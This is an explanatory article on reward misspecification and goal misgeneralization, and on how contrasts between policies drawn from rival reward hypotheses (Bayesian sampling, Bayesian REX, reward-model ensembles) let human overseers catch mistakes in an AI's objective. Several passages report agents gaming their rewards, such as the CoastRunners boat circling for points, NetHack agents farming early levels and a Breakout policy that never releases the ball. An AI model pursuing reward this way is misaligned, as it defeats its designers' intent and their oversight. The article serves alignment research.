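# Showing overseers how an AI's behavior would differ under rival objectives

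## Why several objectives can fit the same evidence

Comparing how an AI system would behave under rival objectives can reveal mistakes in what people have asked it to do. Suppose a designer tells a robot to drive quickly across open ground to a target, but forgets about lava because none of the test maps had any. Before the robot goes out, a program draws two routes on a map that does have lava. One runs straight through the lava, which is what the robot would do if lava were harmless, and the other runs around it, which is what the robot would do if lava were penalized. A person picks the detour, so the designer learns that the instructions were missing something before losing a robot.

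*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the lava robot example, slightly simplified here, to show where such mistakes come from. Designers choose instructions that work in the situations they have thought of, then send the machine into a world that contains situations they haven't.

An *objective* is whatever people train or instruct a system to achieve. They may write it as a formula, state it in words, or let the system learn it from their feedback. A *reward function* expresses an objective as numerical scores for states of the world, actions or whole outputs. A *policy* is a rule for what the system does in each situation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes standard training as a kind of search through possible policies for one that collects as much reward as possible. Designers therefore shape the behavior indirectly,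 by setting the reward function. The *overseer* is the person who judges that behavior and can have the objective changed. In a small project, the overseer and the designer may well be the same person.

*Misspecification* is a gap between the objective people gave the system and what they want. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe a reward function as misspecified to the extent that its scores fail to match the designer's actual preferences. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, retell the best-known case, which involves a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Researchers trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats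 and went the wrong way, it outscored human players by 20 percent on average. The same collection also describes agents from a 2021 competition that earned high scores in the dungeon game NetHack by staying on the early levels and killing monsters, although the goal of the game is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and bring it back up.

Anyone who watches the boat for a minute can see that something is wrong. The missing penalty for lava is harder to notice, because the robot behaved perfectly on every map the designer looked at.

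### The lava robot in numbers

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every step, so shorter routes score better. Consider two *value hypotheses*, which are candidates for what people actually want that fit the evidence so far. Hypothesis A gives no extra penalty for lava, while hypothesis B subtracts a further 10 points for each lava cell the robot enters. The designer tested the robot only on maps without lava. On those maps, every route gets the same score under A as under B, so the best route is also the same, and more tests without lava would not help the designer tell which hypothesis is right.

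Now comes a new map, with a short route that crosses lava and a longer one that avoids it.

| Route | Steps | Lava cells | Total under A | Total under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 4 | 2 | −4 | −4 − 20 = −24 |
| Detour | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

The short route scores higher under A (−4 against −8), while the detour scores higher under B (−8 against −24). If people want B and the robot follows A, it scores 16 points lower than it could have, compared with 4 points lower if they want A and it follows B. Researchers call this shortfall, measured under the objective people intended, *regret*.

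An overseer's choice of route on one map only narrows the range of possible lava penalties. If the robot loses *c* points for each lava cell, the short route totals −(4 + 2*c*), so the detour is better whenever *c* is above 2. Choosing the detour rules out penalties below 2 but not penalties of 3, 10 or 500. That is enough for this map, since the robot would take the detour under any of those three.

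Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a consequence from cases like this one. The reward function that a designer writes, the *proxy reward*, should count as evidence about the intended reward function and not as its definition. Reward functions that would have produced similar behavior on the test maps should then count as equally likely, whichever of them the designer happened to write down. A designer who forgot lava wrote A. That gives A no lead over B, because B would have passed all the same tests. (Their paper turns this into a formula for the probability of each candidate.)

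### When the ambiguity does harm

The problem is general, and researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer a reward function from behavior, ran into it long before the lava robot example. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why behavior in one fixed environment cannot identify the reward function behind it. First, a reward function that gives everything the same score makes all behavior optimal, so it fits any observation. Second, rescaling a reward function doesn't change which behavior is optimal, so the robot would drive exactly as before if every penalty in the lava example were doubled. Third, two reward functions that differ by more than scale may both make the observed behavior optimal, as A and B do.

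More data of the same sort does not resolve the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that some ambiguity survives even an infinite supply of demonstrations or comparisons, and gives a test for whether it matters. Let *f* be what the evidence reveals about a reward function, and *g* what somebody wants to compute from that function. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions with the same *f* also have the same *g*. For the robot, *f* is its best behavior on lava-free maps. If *g* is the best route on another lava-free map, the ambiguity between A and B never needs to be resolved. If *g* is the best route on the map with lava, *f*(A) equals *f*(B) but *g*(A) and *g*(B) differ, so someone has to find out which is right.

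Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that behavior in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to an added constant. Their proof covers problems with entropy regularization, a mathematical term that favors some randomness in behavior, so it does not apply to every robot. Still, it is a good reason to collect evidence from new situations instead of more evidence from the old ones.

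### A wrong objective and a wrongly learned goal

A robot can end up in lava even if its reward function was correct. Suppose the designer did think of lava and wrote B, but still trained the robot only on lava-free maps. On those maps, a policy that ignores lava and a policy that avoids it both earn full reward. Which one training produces depends on the biases and accidents of the learning process, so the robot may end up acting as if A were its goal even though it was trained on B throughout.

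Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use their title's phrase for this failure: a system competently pursues an unintended goal even though its feedback in training was correct. With misspecification, the feedback itself is wrong. With goal misgeneralization the feedback is right as far as it goes, but it is compatible with more than one goal. (A robot that simply gets stuck at the edge of the lava has yet another problem, which Ngo and colleagues call capability misgeneralization.)

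The classic demonstration uses the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the result, with no change to the reward function.

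*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" can stand in for "go to the cheese". The paper calls a maze *non-distinguishing* if every best way of pursuing the stand-in goal is also a best way of pursuing the true one, and *distinguishing* if some best way of pursuing the stand-in does badly on the true goal. It proves that when distinguishing mazes are rare enough in training, a mouse that always heads for the corner can score close enough to the best possible that ordinary, approximate training may settle on it. The designer's lava-free maps were all non-distinguishing in this sense.

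A system whose training left its goal open may still behave consistently, so erratic behavior may not be there to reveal the gap. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and color in small mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 new environments. Nothing in training had fixed how the agents should choose. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often, with about 90 percent accuracy on pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape generally influenced the choice more than color, and goals from an early stage of training persisted after a later stage had set new ones. These are toy agents, but the results suggest that a system can acquire fairly definite preferences that its training didn't specify, whether or not anyone chose them.

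Telling the two failures apart in a real system can be hard. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fit the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, and they may have rewarded answers like this one. In that case, the feedback was wrong. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

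The distinction matters because the two problems need different repairs. A misspecified objective has to change, and contrasts can help a person see how. If the objective was already right, rewriting it does not help, and the system needs training in more varied situations. The routes a planner computes from A and B show which behavior each objective favors, but not what a trained network has learned. To find that out, someone has to put the trained robot on the lava map and watch. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if two goals call for the same behavior throughout training, a method that accepts any policy that does well in training may produce the wrong policy.

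### The working parts

Designers already correct objectives by trial and error. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe the usual cycle for a self-driving car. An engineer writes a reward function that works in a few traffic scenes, tests the car in more of them, finds one where the car misbehaves, and revises the function. The cycle sometimes continues after the car is on the road.

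One alternative is to make the machine cautious. The robot that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested judges each option by its worst score under any plausible reward function. In the example above, the worst scores are −24 for the short route and −8 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour without asking anyone. But such a robot avoids anything unfamiliar, and the researchers concede that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expected the key next step to be asking the designer follow-up questions. Shah and colleagues make a related suggestion for goal misgeneralization, which is to keep every function that fits the training data and defer to humans where the functions disagree.

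A system that asks in this way has five parts, which run in order:

1. Produce hypotheses. A person or a program assembles several objectives that all fit the evidence so far. Here there are two, A and B.
2. Turn each hypothesis into behavior. Few people can judge a list of numerical weights, but most can judge a route, so a planner computes the best route under A and the best route under B.
3. Find a revealing situation. The program searches for a map on which the two routes differ. Every lava-free map fails this test.
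4. Show the contrast. A *contrast* is two or more behaviors in the same situation, each produced under a different value hypothesis. The overseer sees the short route and the detour on one map.
5. Use the answer. A vote for the detour counts against A and against any lava cost below 2. The designer or the program revises the objective, and another round can start with the hypotheses that remain.

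Rival objectives may lead to the same behavior in nearly every situation, so much depends on finding one where they differ. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will hit several people unless someone diverts it toward one. A driver who minimizes deaths and a driver who refuses to divert harm onto anyone act alike when either track is empty or when fewer people are on the current track than on the other. They act differently only in the rare case where more people are on the current track but the other track isn't empty. The paper's method therefore generates hypothetical cases like this and asks the user about them.

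Published systems require different input from the person. Reddy and colleagues have the user label behavior as good, unsafe or neutral. In He and Dragan's system, the designer sees a new environment where the current reward function is likely to fail, then revises that function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to contrasting rival objectives, because the designer chooses between reward functions by looking at the behavior each produces.

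Their example is an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. She likes cheap tickets but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward function counts only price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and the assistant switches to a $7 nonstop. Alice thinks she is done, but she has forgotten overnight flights, and the assistant later books one. A well-chosen question would have caught this by offering her two reward functions that both ignore stops, one that books the $6 flight and one that books an $8 daytime flight. The question works because Alice would never take either flight over the $7 nonstop. Her favorite flight had already revealed all it could about her preferences, and only a choice between two worse ones reveals her dislike of flying at night.

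In a contrast, each route comes from a known hypothesis, so the overseer's choice bears directly on A against B. A more familiar kind of feedback may look much the same to the overseer. In the procedure that Dharna and colleagues quote from a 2017 project, a person periodically watches two video clips of one agent and decides which comes closer to the goal. Whether a program picks the pair at random or looks for an informative one, it can choose only among things that this agent has done. On a lava-free map, the overseer might see a 6-step route next to a 7-step route and prefer the shorter one, as both A and B predict. On the lava map, a robot trained under A takes the short route nearly every time. Both clips then show it driving through lava, so the overseer never sees the detour and can only choose the better of two lava crossings.

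Random pairs are sometimes informative, but when Mindermann and colleagues compared the two approaches in flight booking and a simple navigation task, questions chosen for their expected information worked clearly better than random ones. The advantage grew in later rounds, probably because a random question seldom addresses the little uncertainty left by then. The designers in the experiment were simulated, with answers drawn from the same formula that the method assumes, so it could not test whether real people find such questions easy to answer.

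## Sampling rival objectives from a posterior

A person can think of two rival objectives for the lava robot without a computer. This is harder for real reward functions, which may contain dozens of numbers, or thousands if the function is a neural network. A great many combinations of these numbers may fit what people have shown or told the system. Bayes' rule gives each combination a probability, and a program can then draw rivals at random, picking the more probable ones more often.

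Write *R* for a candidate reward function and *D* for the evidence. The rule is:

P(*R* | *D*) = P(*D* | *R*) × P(*R*) / P(*D*)

P(*R*) is the *prior*, the probability of the candidate before the evidence. P(*D* | *R*) is the *likelihood*, the probability that people would have produced this evidence if *R* were what they wanted. P(*D*) is the same for every candidate and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing the left-hand side for every candidate gives the *posterior*.

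Suppose hypothesis A gives no extra penalty for lava, hypothesis B subtracts 10 points per lava cell, and each has a prior probability of one half. On a map without lava, every route gets the same total under both hypotheses. A six-step route, for example, totals −6. Evidence from such maps therefore has the same likelihood under A and B, say 0.3, and the posterior probability of A is 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), or one half. More lava-free tests would shrink both likelihoods by the same factor, so the posterior would stay at one half. Similarly, a designer who began 90 percent sure of A would still be 90 percent sure after any number of these tests.

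### Likelihoods for three kinds of evidence

Suppose a person drives the robot by remote control while a program records every move. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the Bayesian treatment of such demonstrations to a 2007 paper by Ramachandran and Amir, and they still use the same kind of likelihood. For each recorded move, the probability of what the person did is:

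P(*a* | *s*, *R*) = exp(β × *Q*(*s*, *a*)) / sum over all *b* of exp(β × *Q*(*s*, *b*))

Here *s* is the state the robot was in, *a* is the action the person took, and *b* runs over every action they could have taken. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward under *R* for taking action *a* in state *s* and then acting as well as possible afterward (later rewards usually count for a little less). The exponential function, exp, turns higher totals into higher probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the recorded actions gives P(*D* | *R*).

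The remaining symbol, β (beta), is the *rationality parameter*, which stands for how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, so their driving is no evidence of their objective. As β grows, the formula comes closer to describing a person who never makes a mistake.

Choices between two pieces of behavior have a simpler likelihood, the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from a 1952 statistics paper. If a person compares routes *i* and *j*, the probability that they pick *i* is:

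P(*i* over *j* | *R*) = exp(β × *R*(*i*)) / (exp(β × *R*(*i*)) + exp(β × *R*(*j*)))

*R*(*i*) is the total reward of route *i*, so nobody has to work out the best possible behavior. On the lava map from the earlier example, the detour scores 4 points less than the short route under A and 16 points more under B. The chance that a person picks the detour is then:

| β | If A is what they want | If B is what they want |
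|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 83% |
| 1 | 2% | almost 100% |

With β at 1, one vote for the detour nearly rules out A. With β at 0.1, the same vote is only about twice as likely under B as under A. Someone has to choose β or estimate it, and the choice decides how fast the program becomes confident. (Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every entry in the table unchanged, so choices reveal only the product of the two. Researchers often fix the scale of the rewards by convention.)

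The designer's own reward function is evidence too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the likelihood of a proxy reward as:

P(proxy | *w*) = exp(β × *w*·φ) / *Z*(*w*)

The letter *w* stands for the weights in a candidate reward function, such as the penalties for each step and each lava cell. φ lists how many steps the robot would take and how many lava cells it would enter on the test maps if it followed the proxy. Multiplying each count by its weight and adding the results gives *w*·φ, the behavior's score under the candidate. This time β stands for how good the designer is at writing reward functions. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written.

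A proxy is therefore probable under a candidate objective if the behavior it leads to on the test maps scores well under that candidate, compared with the behavior other proxies would have led to. On lava-free maps the lava count is zero whichever proxy the designer writes, so the numerator and denominator of this probability are the same for A and B. Even if the designer wrote down A itself, the two hypotheses stay at one half each.

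*Z*(*w*) is hard to compute because every term in it requires planning a route for another proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One sums over only a sample of proxies. The other treats the proxy as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behavior it produces on the test maps, so a higher β means more demonstrations, and then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Combined with cautious planning, both shortcuts kept the robot off the lava in simple problems where it could sense terrain types directly. All the methods did worse when a classifier that had not been trained on lava labeled the terrain first, because it sometimes classified lava as the target.

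### From probabilities to rival policies

For two hypotheses, the formulas are enough. If the lava penalty could be any number, or if there are 65 weights, nobody can list the candidates, so programs draw samples instead. The standard method is *Markov chain Monte Carlo*:

1. Start with any candidate reward function.
2. Nudge its weights at random to get a new candidate.
3. Multiply likelihood by prior for both candidates, and divide the new result by the old one.
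4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the ratio is larger, move to the new candidate; otherwise stay put.
5. Record the current candidate and go back to step 2.

In the long run, the chain spends time on each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability, so after a warm-up period the recorded candidates serve as a sample from the posterior. P(*D*) cancels in step 3, so the program never has to compute it.

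Suppose the lava penalty *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and all the evidence comes from lava-free maps. Every penalty fits the evidence equally well, so the ratio is always 1 and the chain moves freely over the whole range. About a fifth of the samples fall below 2, and the rest above. A planner then finds the best route for each sample on the map with lava. Penalties below 2 give the short route and those above 2 give the detour, so a thousand sampled reward functions produce only two routes. The program shows these routes side by side, so the overseer can compare them without looking at any penalties.

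*Particle filtering* suits evidence that arrives one answer at a time. The program keeps a fixed number of candidate objectives, called particles, and assigns each a probability. After each answer, it updates the probabilities, then replaces the most improbable candidates with slightly varied copies of more probable ones.

A finite sample can leave out some rival objectives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a robot that judged routes by the worst reward among its samples. It did better when it found the worst case separately at each step than when it judged the whole route by a single sample. They suspected that the whole-route version needs one sample that assigns a low reward to every type of terrain, which a limited set may not contain. Contrasts have the same weakness, because the overseer sees only the rivals that the sampler drew.

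The sets of sampled objectives are often small. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 100 warm-up steps followed by 200, 500 and 1,000 steps for three test environments. The researchers kept only every other sample, because neighboring samples in a chain resemble each other, and restarted the chain whenever new demonstrations came in.

Running rival policies in the real world can cause losses. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) analyzes a setting in which a system runs two policies in each episode and receives a comparison between them. Regret includes the shortfall of both policies, so it would count the loss of a robot that a rival policy drove into lava. An overseer can see the same mistake on a drawn map or in a simulator without losing a robot.

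### Differences that evidence cannot reveal

Some of the spread in a posterior remains however much evidence comes in. Researchers call this *partial identifiability*, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that it is not caused by any particular estimation method. Skalse and colleagues catalogued which changes to a reward function cannot be detected from which kinds of evidence, and these include both harmless and dangerous changes.

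*Potential shaping* is a harmless change to the reward. It assigns every place on the map a number Φ and adds Φ(new place) − Φ(old place) to the robot's reward at each step. (With discounting, the first term shrinks slightly.) Along a route, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ is −5 at the start and 0 at the target, every complete route gains exactly 5 points. Under A, the short route rises from −4 to 1 and the detour from −8 to −3. The gap is still 4, so the robot drives as before. Nobody can tell from demonstrations whether people have the shaped or the unshaped version in mind, but this doesn't matter, because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment.

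The lava penalty is dangerous. It concerns places that the robot could not reach during testing, so the evidence leaves it completely open.

Trouble can also hide on ground the robot has covered many times. Imagine ice on which the robot slips left or right with equal chance. One reward function pays 5 points for slipping left and takes away 5 for slipping right; another pays nothing either way. Both average zero, so they recommend the same driving, and no number of demonstrations on that ice can tell them apart. Then someone fits new tires that always make the robot slip right, and the two reward functions differ by 5 points at every slip. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this: wherever actions have different effects in the new environment, a reward function that fits the old demonstrations perfectly can assign any average reward at all. (The proof needs reward functions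 that depend on where the robot lands. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, this loophole closes.)

Choices between behaviors are more informative here than demonstrations. A person who watches a slip to the left and a slip to the right and picks the better one supplies the information the demonstrations lacked. Skalse and colleagues find that, in the idealized case where people compare pieces of behavior of any length any number of times, only the rewards for impossible events remain undetermined.

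That result depends on people making mistakes. A person who never errs and picks the detour reveals only that the lava penalty is above 2. If they err as the Bradley-Terry model predicts with β at 0.1, they pick the detour 55 percent of the time for a penalty of 3 and 83 percent of the time for a penalty of 10, so their error rate indicates the size of the penalty. Real people's mistakes may not follow this model, so this inference is risky to rely on. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that choices identify a reward function better when people judge a clip by its regret than when they add up its rewards.

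### Bayesian REX

For a long time, sampling worked only on small problems. The likelihood of a demonstration contains *Q*, which depends on the best possible behavior, so the program has to solve a planning problem for every proposed step in the chain. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, put the training time for a single sample at more than ten hours for an Atari video game.

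Their method, Bayesian REX (for "reward extrapolation"), used choices instead, since those require only the total reward of games already recorded. They took a network trained to predict reward from the screen and froze everything except its last layer, which made the reward at any moment a weighted sum of 65 features. The program added up each feature over each recorded game once. Scoring a new candidate then took little more than multiplying those totals by 65 weights. A laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

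Brown and Niekum tested this on five Atari games, using 12 recordings of mediocre play for each. They ranked the recordings by true game score rather than by human judgment. Agents trained on the average of the sampled reward functions beat the best recording in four of the five games.

The samples also made it possible to check a policy without knowing the true score, by computing its total reward under every sampled reward function and looking at the average and the 5th percentile, a pessimistic estimate that only one sample in twenty falls below. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, Brown and Niekum tried a policy that never releases the ball. It scores nothing, but the game continues until the emulator times out, and the learned rewards tended to favor long games.

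| Game | Policy | Average over samples | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Barely trained | 0.8 | −1.7 | 2.2 |
| Breakout | Never releases the ball | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 0 |
| Beam Rider | Best of four partly trained on the true score | 20.7 | 9.6 | 2,618.5 |
| Beam Rider | Trained on the average sampled reward | 97.4 | 61.2 | 878.7 |
| Enduro | Worst of four partly trained on the true score | −12.0 | −163.0 | 7.7 |
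| Enduro | Trained on the likeliest sampled reward | 208.6 | −176.5 | 569.7 |

Of the policies tried in Breakout, the one that did not play had the highest average total across the sampled reward functions. But some of those reward functions gave it a very low total, which showed up in its 5th percentile. This is a good reason to keep many candidate reward functions instead of only the best one.

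No simple rule holds once the other games are included. In Enduro, the 5th percentile ranked the policy with the highest true score last. In Beam Rider, both measures ranked one policy above another that scored about three times as much. Brown and Niekum suspected that the frozen features fit the rankings too closely. If so, more samples would not help, because every sample uses the same 65 features.

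### Cheaper samples from larger models

Bajgar and colleagues returned to demonstrations and avoided the planning problem by learning *Q* first. Computing *Q* from a reward function is slow, but computing the reward from *Q* only requires subtracting the discounted value of the best action in the next state from *Q*(*s*, *a*). Their program learns a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over *Q* and computes the rewards from it. On 100 random 8-by-8 grids, its 90 percent intervals contained the true reward for 90.1 percent of squares, compared with 52.1 percent for an older fast method. The program also learned two Atari games from raw pixels.

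A sound posterior can also make correct behavior look reckless, as happened on the grids. Five demonstrations of five moves each covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, so the posterior still gave some probability to many of the others being bad. The best policy under the true reward crossed such squares. On a scale where random driving scores about 0 and the best policy 100 under the true reward, that policy averaged −4.1 over the worst tenth of the posterior, while a policy planned from the posterior itself scored 59.9. A person who knows that the unvisited squares are harmless could resolve the uncertainty with one answer.

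For language models, the uncertainty is usually about a *reward model*, a neural network trained on human judgments to predict how good an output is. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, train one in the usual way, then measure how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights in its last layer move away from their final values. A weight is uncertain if it can move far without making the fit much worse. This *Laplace approximation* gives a Gaussian over roughly 512 weights, from which a program can draw any number of reward models. The sampled models all share the same frozen lower layers, as in Bayesian REX.

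PreferenceEKF, a method from September 2026, lets the samples differ throughout the network. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, first train a reward model on eight answered comparisons and record how its weights move. They use those movements to extract 200 directions, each of which changes many weights together. An extended Kalman filter, a tracking method from robotics and signal processing, then maintains a Gaussian over the 200 coordinates and corrects it after each new answer, without going back over the old ones. The program generates a rival reward function by drawing 200 numbers from this Gaussian and converting them into a full set of weights.

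Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated tasks, including running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each method got 60 more comparisons, and roughly 5 to 15 percent of the simulated answers were wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted unseen choices better than three rivals: a Laplace approximation, an ensemble of five separately trained networks (a common stand-in for posterior samples), and dropout, which switches off random parts of one network. It did about as well as Markov chain Monte Carlo on the last layer, and took about 12 minutes instead of 780. The comparison of running times somewhat favors PreferenceEKF, because the other methods retrained on all the answers each time. But when Zhou and Biyik limited the other methods to the same computing budget, the three that rely on ordinary training failed to learn the preferences at all.

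Choosing questions for their expected information gave PreferenceEKF no statistically significant advantage over choosing them at random. And when the answers came from crowds of real people, none of the methods predicted them well. Zhou and Biyik think this is because people in the crowd disagreed with one another, which a single bell curve cannot represent. If half the people want no lava penalty and half want 10 points, a bell curve centers on 5, which neither half wants. They suggest particle filters for such cases, since a set of particles can form two clusters, though they would probably be slower. They also leave open whether the method would work for reward models as large as today's language models.

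Training the rival policies still takes substantial computation. Zhou and Biyik averaged their sampled reward functions before training a policy, while Brown and Niekum trained one policy on the average and one on the likeliest sample. A contrast needs a separate policy for each of at least two samples. The arithmetic of Bayesian REX could reduce this work, because once a program has a policy's feature totals, it can score that policy under any sampled reward function almost instantly. A designer could train a few dozen varied policies once and have the program pick the best of them for each sample. The overseer would then see the best policy in the collection, which may be much worse than the best possible policy for that objective.

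## Using ensembles of reward models

Sampling from a posterior gets harder as the reward model grows. Bayesian REX was fast because each sample consisted of only 65 weights. A reward model built on a language model has billions of weights, and checking a single candidate means running the whole network over every comparison people have made. The Laplace approximation requires a table of how each pair of weights jointly affects the fit, which for 2 billion weights would have about 4 quintillion entries. Researchers therefore usually apply it only to the last layer or to a small add-on, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in reward models.

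An *ensemble* is a cruder substitute. Researchers train several reward models on the same human choices, with some randomness in each run, and treat the results as rival value hypotheses. The members should agree on questions the choices settle, but may differ by chance on questions the choices leave open. However, the share of members that match a hypothesis isn't necessarily its posterior probability. If four out of five members penalize lava, that doesn't mean there is an 80 percent chance that people want a lava penalty.

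### Separate networks and shared ones

The randomness can enter at several points. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) started every member from the same pretrained language model, which had already learned to predict text. They gave each copy a new final layer with random weights, then trained the whole copy on human comparisons. They also varied the training data by flipping a virtual coin for each member and comparison to decide whether that comparison counted double or not at all.

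In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each, to compare ensemble members that shared a pretrained model with members that didn't.

Full copies of a reward model take a lot of computation, so many systems share one large network. It converts a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, and several small networks called *heads* each convert that list into a score. Often only the heads are trained. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) generalized this idea. An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, called an index, and each value of the index gives a different version of the prediction. The paper's small add-on for existing networks estimated uncertainty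 better than ensembles of hundreds of members, with a fraction of the computation.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) built a reward model of this kind on Gemma, a language model with 9 billion weights, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. For each of 100 index values, the reward model adds the outputs of two small networks to a common score. One network has fixed random weights, and the other learns. The learning network can cancel the fixed network's random output on answers like those in the training data, but training doesn't make it do so on unfamiliar answers, so the 100 scores spread out there.

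### Measuring disagreement

Suppose an ensemble has *K* members, and *r*ₖ(*x*, *y*) is the score that member *k* gives to answer *y* for prompt *x*. The ensemble's estimate is usually the mean:

*m*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*K*) × sum over *k* of *r*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

Its uncertainty is the standard deviation:

*u*(*x*, *y*) = √[ (1/(*K* − 1)) × sum over *k* of (*r*ₖ(*x*, *y*) − *m*(*x*, *y*))² ]

Five reward models for the lava robot, all trained on lava-free maps, could by chance end up with lava penalties of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 points per cell. On the earlier map, the short route takes 4 steps and crosses 2 lava cells, while the detour takes 8 steps.

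| Member | Lava penalty | Short route | Detour | Predicted chance that a person picks the short route (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −4 | −8 | 98% |
| 2 | 1 | −6 | −8 | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | −10 | −8 | 12% |
| 4 | 6 | −16 | −8 | under 1% |
| 5 | 10 | −24 | −8 | under 1% |
| Mean | 4 | −12 | −8 | |
| Standard deviation | | 8.1 | 0 | |

The reward models all give the detour the same score but give the short route widely different scores, which suggests that the evidence didn't determine how bad lava is.

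The standard deviation can also be large even when the members agree on how much better one answer is than another. A member's predictions of human choices depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 points to every score wouldn't change them. If one member scores the two routes −4 and −8 and another scores them 96 and 92, both favor the short route by 4 points, yet the standard deviation for each route is about 71. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty during training, (*r*(preferred answer) + *r*(rejected answer))², which pulls both members toward scores of 2 and −2. *RewardUQ* describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

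Real reward models can disagree widely even about ordinary answers. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same data and settings. The ten gave widely varying scores to the same correct answer to a question about who created Superman. On each of four sets of test questions, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, the median variance of the ten scores was above 3, a standard deviation of nearly 2 points. The gap between the better and the worse answer also varied from model to model, so the models differed by more than a constant added to all of a model's scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2-point increase in that gap multiplies the odds of choosing the better answer by about seven.

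These ten models shared nearly all their weights, because Banerjee and colleagues partly trained one 2-billion-weight network, froze it, and attached ten heads of 2,048 weights each. Full copies might have disagreed more, since their internal features could also have diverged. Each head was a single linear layer, and such layers tend to converge on the same solution when trained long enough on fixed features. These heads were trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of their disagreement may be left over from their random starting weights. A large variance also doesn't establish that the ten models would pick different answers, which a contrast requires.

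### Getting a contrast from the scores

An ensemble can produce a contrast without a separately trained policy for each member:

1. A language model writes *N* answers to the same prompt, say 16.
2. Every member of the ensemble scores all 16.
3. The program takes the top-scoring answer for each member.
4. It removes duplicates and shows the overseer what is left.

Picking the best of *N* answers is a simple policy, so each answer on the screen shows behavior under one value hypothesis. If the five members in the table scored a batch of routes that included both the short route and the detour, members 1 and 2 would select the short route and the other three would select the detour, so the overseer would see two routes.

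Eisenstein and colleagues provide direct evidence that this can work for language models. On ordinary test data for judging summaries and helpful replies, their reward models of the same size differed in accuracy by about a percentage point or less. But two models from different pretraining runs ranked a different answer first out of 16 more than half the time. Models built on the same pretrained model agreed more often. Rankings diverged further after the researchers trained a language model to score well on one of the reward models, so fully training a policy for each ensemble member would probably give sharper contrasts, but it would take much more compute.

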